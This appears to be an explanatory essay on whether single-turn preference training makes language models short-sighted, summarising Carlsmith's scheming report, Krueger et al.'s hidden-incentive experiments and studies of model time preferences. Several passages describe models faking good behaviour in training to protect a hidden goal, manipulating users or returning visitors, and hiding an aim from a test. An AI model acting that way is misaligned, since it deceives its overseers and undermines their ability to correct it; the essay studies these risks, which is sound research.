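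In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. This goal could survive even if it made the model perform slightly worse in training, because the pressure from training may be too weak to remove it. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion.

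Pretraining also makes a model less short-sighted than the training objective suggests. Each prediction is only of the next token, but in a transformer, the usual design for language models, later positions in a text can use computations from earlier ones. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, training therefore shapes the earlier computations to help with later predictions too. In a conversation transcript, those predictions include later turns. However, the text is already fixed, so pretraining doesn't reward a model for making later text easier to predict.

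Preference training can also encourage concern for the future when raters score responses by their expected long-term effects. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, an AI adds features to a program, and a programmer scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. The AI can earn high scores by forecasting the number of new users and choosing features that will attract more. Carlsmith concludes that goals reaching beyond the episode become more likely when training uses long episodes, or when it uses short episodes to induce long-term optimization.

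An AI that forecasts the future may still care only about its present score. Suppose it knows that a feature will drive users away, but the programmer scoring its response expects the feature to be popular. An AI that wants a high score will propose the feature, while one that wants more users won't. Training favours the first AI in this case, but it can't distinguish between the two AIs when their forecast matches the programmer's.

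A long-term aim could even raise the present score, an argument that *Non-myopia stories* credits to the researcher Evan Hubinger. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps, although its reward counts every colour. If it came to care about having blue stamps in the future, and understood that training might change its preference, it could collect every colour for now to prevent that change. Its score would rise, so one-step training could favour the long-term aim. Training might instead remove the preference for blue, and the essay offers only conjecture about which change would be easier.

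Researchers have observed some models taking later consequences into account when they act in training, so the concern is more than theoretical. It is hard to tell whether single-turn preference training contributes to this behavior, because developers usually combine it with other stages. Many assistants also train on whole agent tasks, where early actions do receive credit for later success.

### What counts as an episode

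Training on single responses may still reward long-term behaviour if a reply affects rewards in a later episode. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski describes an episode as a period whose rewards the designer assumes are self-enclosed, so that only actions within the period get credit for them. This works well for a game of chess, but an animal can't divide its life into independent periods.

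In single-turn training, the assumption is that a chatbot's reply doesn't affect the scores of other replies. This holds while the prompts and the reward model stay fixed, but it can fail when developers retrain on logged conversations.

Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the episode that people would naturally pick out from what he calls the incentivized episode, the stretch of time whose consequences training directly pressures a model to care about. Training does not penalize a model for ignoring anything that happens after the incentivized episode.

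Carlsmith gives an interaction with a user as a natural episode for a chatbot. In single-turn training with fixed prompts, the incentivized episode is shorter, lasting only one reply. If the scores come from logged outcomes, the episode can extend to the end of the conversation.

An overseer who predicted every later consequence perfectly could produce the same training updates as the consequences themselves. Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode excludes this case because it counts only consequences that actually occur and then influence training. Under it, far-sighted approval doesn't lengthen the episode, though he notes that such approval could still produce a model that pursues long-term goals. He recommends looking closely at how a model was trained, and running experiments, before deciding how long its incentivized episode is.

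### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments of this kind on small learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied algorithms that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks could raise its accuracy by making its readers more predictable. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

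In the main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. The table gives its reward at each step.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by one point. An agent that always cooperates gets an average reward of 0, while one that always defects gets −½. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives the higher discounted return if γ is above ½. The test sets γ to zero, so an agent that follows its training objective should defect.

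REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, almost always learned to defect. The reward at each step can be written as

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{cooperated before}]-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[\text{cooperates now}]-\tfrac12$$

where each **1** equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The term for past cooperation doesn't depend on the current move, so it acts like a baseline and contributes nothing to the update on average. Only the half-point cost of cooperating now remains, and it pushes the policy towards defection.

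Carlsmith wondered whether an unexpectedly good episode might reinforce whatever policy led to it. In this game, a good starting position strengthens the update for whichever move comes next, and the effects on cooperation and defection cancel out on average.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, didn't always defect. Krueger and colleagues again set γ to zero and let the agent pick a random move 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

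The agent, a Q-learner, kept one value for each move, based on the rewards it had received for that move. If cooperation and defection were equally common as previous moves, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the agent tended to repeat its previous move. If it does so with probability p, defecting averages ½ − p and cooperating averages p − 1, so cooperating looks better once p exceeds ¾. This happens because the value for cooperating includes rewards that came from having cooperated on the previous move.

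*Non-myopia stories* describes how a model could reach a similar result by reasoning. The stamp collector might help tomorrow's collector because yesterday's collector was similar and so probably helped it. The essay adds that one-step training would usually select against such help, since helping gives up reward today.

### An outer loop of selection

Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, in which many agents train side by side. After every interval, a program replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of agents from the best fifth and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. Each agent's own updates still used a discount factor of zero, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate.

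The outer loop could compare agents after their earlier moves had affected their rewards. An agent that had recently cooperated was more likely to have a good reward at the end of the interval, so the program was more likely to copy it. Short intervals made the effect stronger because selection happened more often.

Even an interval of one step could produce cooperation, perhaps because agents that cooperate now have probably cooperated before. To separate this effect from that of a longer time horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population method with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized the total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

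They found a similar result in a prediction task. A learner could deliberately guess one number badly to make another number easier to guess at the next step. Learners rarely did this under ordinary training but often did under population-based training.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits another. In both small tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its usual level. The main exception was a small population with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

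Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more than ordinary training did, though only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that articles influence readers, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect on real people.

### Selection among chatbots

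These experiments show that a discount factor of zero isn't enough to rule out long-term behaviour, because the algorithm and any selection around it also matter. But they used no language models or human preferences, so they can't establish what preference training does to a chatbot. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, so the REINFORCE result is more relevant to them than the Q-learning result. When the prompts are fixed, a reply also can't improve a later prompt.

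Developers can add an outer loop unintentionally. Suppose a company trains sixteen versions of a chatbot and releases the one whose users come back most often. The company could end up releasing a version that keeps people returning by making each reply slightly less satisfying.

Carlsmith notes that an outer loop may, depending on the details, exert much weaker selection pressure than gradient descent. He thinks more abstract loops, such as researchers trying several learning algorithms and keeping the best, are generally weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely AI systems are to scheme. *Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether tuning a training process is strong enough to produce long-term aims. Picking one chatbot out of sixteen gives at most four bits of information, far less than hundreds of thousands of scored replies do.

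Weak selection can still matter for behaviour that doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Suppose one training run in ten happens to produce a chatbot that encourages people to return, with no effect on its scores. Sixteen runs then have about an 81% chance of producing at least one such chatbot. Gradient descent on those scores doesn't discourage the habit, and developers who choose among the runs by return visits are more likely to pick a chatbot that has it.

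Replies can also influence later models through training data. Carlsmith notes that models whose tendencies spread better will tend to become more common over time. If people share dramatic replies more often than plain ones, dramatic replies may make up more of the text that developers collect for the next model. Dramatic replies would then become more common without any model planning it. A myopic model can have long-term effects on its successors, so such effects alone are not evidence of a long-term aim.

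### Money now or money later

Most direct measurements of how trained models value the future use questions about money. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), for example, models chose between receiving $1,000 immediately and receiving between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months.

The researchers compared two ways in which a delayed sum might lose value. Under exponential discounting, it loses the same percentage with every extra month. Under hyperbolic discounting, which often describes people better, the loss is steep at first and then slows down. A sum x after a delay d is worth

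$$U(x,d)=\frac{x}{1+kd}$$

where a larger k means more impatience. The hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and it generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve doesn't establish that by itself, because a hyperbola with a large k gives the future very little weight.

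Studies disagree about how patient models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted delayed money more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than a human benchmark. It used a standard questionnaire, on which people have a discount rate (k) of about 0.013 per day. At that rate, $100 in a hundred days is worth about $43 now, compared with about $71 at 0.004, a rate within the models' range.

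The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't establish that models became more patient over time. Even within one study, asking a 4-billion-parameter model to reason step by step made it more impatient, while the same request made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Some models don't seem to have a stable time preference. A consistent chooser should be more willing to wait when the reward for waiting rises, and less willing when the delay grows. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several designed for reasoning, didn't show this pattern. Instructions can also change a model's choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when prompted to focus on the future.

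Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could respect a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they studied in most detail, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

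Of the 30 models tested, only advanced commercial ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed when deadlines were longer.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found activity patterns in the small Qwen model that ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries. They raised the relative odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4 times by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. The model could therefore represent distant consequences, even though it used this information poorly when it had to meet a deadline.

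None of these five studies can isolate the effect of single-turn preference training. They tested finished models that had been through several kinds of training, and they didn't compare otherwise identical models with and without the preference stage.

Preferring a larger, later payment is also only loosely related to optimizing for later turns in a conversation. A chatbot that maximized only the rating of its current reply could still recommend waiting for $2,000 over taking $1,000 today, if raters considered that sensible advice. Advice to take the money immediately could come from a chatbot that was optimizing for the user's trust next week. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

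### Repeating the same wrong answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on the effect of single-turn training in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in one attempt, rewarding correct answers, and then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. On about 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time.

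They also compared existing models before and after various kinds of single-turn reinforcement learning. The figures below are the percentages of each model's answers that were not repeats. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

| Training method | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 24.3 |
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0 | 65.7 |
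| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0 | 15.4 |

The models differ between rows, so the table can't rank the methods. The share of new answers fell in each case, however.

Liu and colleagues explain this through the spread of a model's answers. Training concentrates probability on fewer answers, which makes repeats more likely. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent attempts match with probability

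$$\sum_y q(y)^2\ \ge\ e^{-H(q)}$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose a model ignores the request to try again and gives one wrong answer with probability 0.93 each time. It will repeat that answer in all five attempts about 70% of the time. This is only an illustration, since a real model can read its earlier attempts and might respond to them.

Short-sightedness explains the repetition less well than the model having had little practice at responding to failure. The model had learned to answer a fresh question, and a conversation containing a rejected answer was a different kind of prompt. A perfect one-step optimizer wouldn't repeat an answer the user had called wrong, because doing so earns nothing even on the current turn.

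Liu and colleagues also trained models on sequences of attempts, adding only a request to try again after each mistake. They rewarded later successes less and penalized repeated answers, most heavily when every answer was the same. This training improved success over several turns by up to 14% compared with ordinary single-turn training, without reducing success on the first attempt.

The comparison with multi-turn training is fairly good evidence that training on isolated problems contributed to the repetition. It doesn't show that preference training has the same effect, because the rewards came from checking answers, not from human preferences. In NVIDIA's single-turn run on requests with several constraints, the model got better at following instructions across turns, so single-turn training doesn't always make models worse at conversation. That run didn't use human preferences either.

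### Testing language models directly

A researcher who co-wrote the 2020 study later proposed giving language models the game against their past selves. The proposal, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, explains that the result would be hard to interpret because the game was designed to test learning algorithms, which receive rewards, while a finished language model has to get its goal some other way.

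A tester could describe the goal in a prompt, but a model that cooperated might just be imitating a far-sighted character from its pretraining text or responding to the wording. One participant in a discussion of the proposal suggested using an invented language to make imitation less likely.

The tester could instead fine-tune the model on the game with one-step rewards. This training should favour defection, so continued cooperation would be more worrying and, under the proposal, fairly strong evidence of a dangerous aim. But a capable model might recognize the game, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect to hide such an aim.

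To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to start with identical copies of a model. They could leave one unchanged, train another on single responses, and train a third on ratings added up over a conversation. They would then test all three on choices where a worse reply now leads to better ratings later. If the copy trained on single responses gave up those later ratings more often than the unchanged copy, its training would be the likely cause. The published studies of time preferences and repeated answers don't make this comparison.
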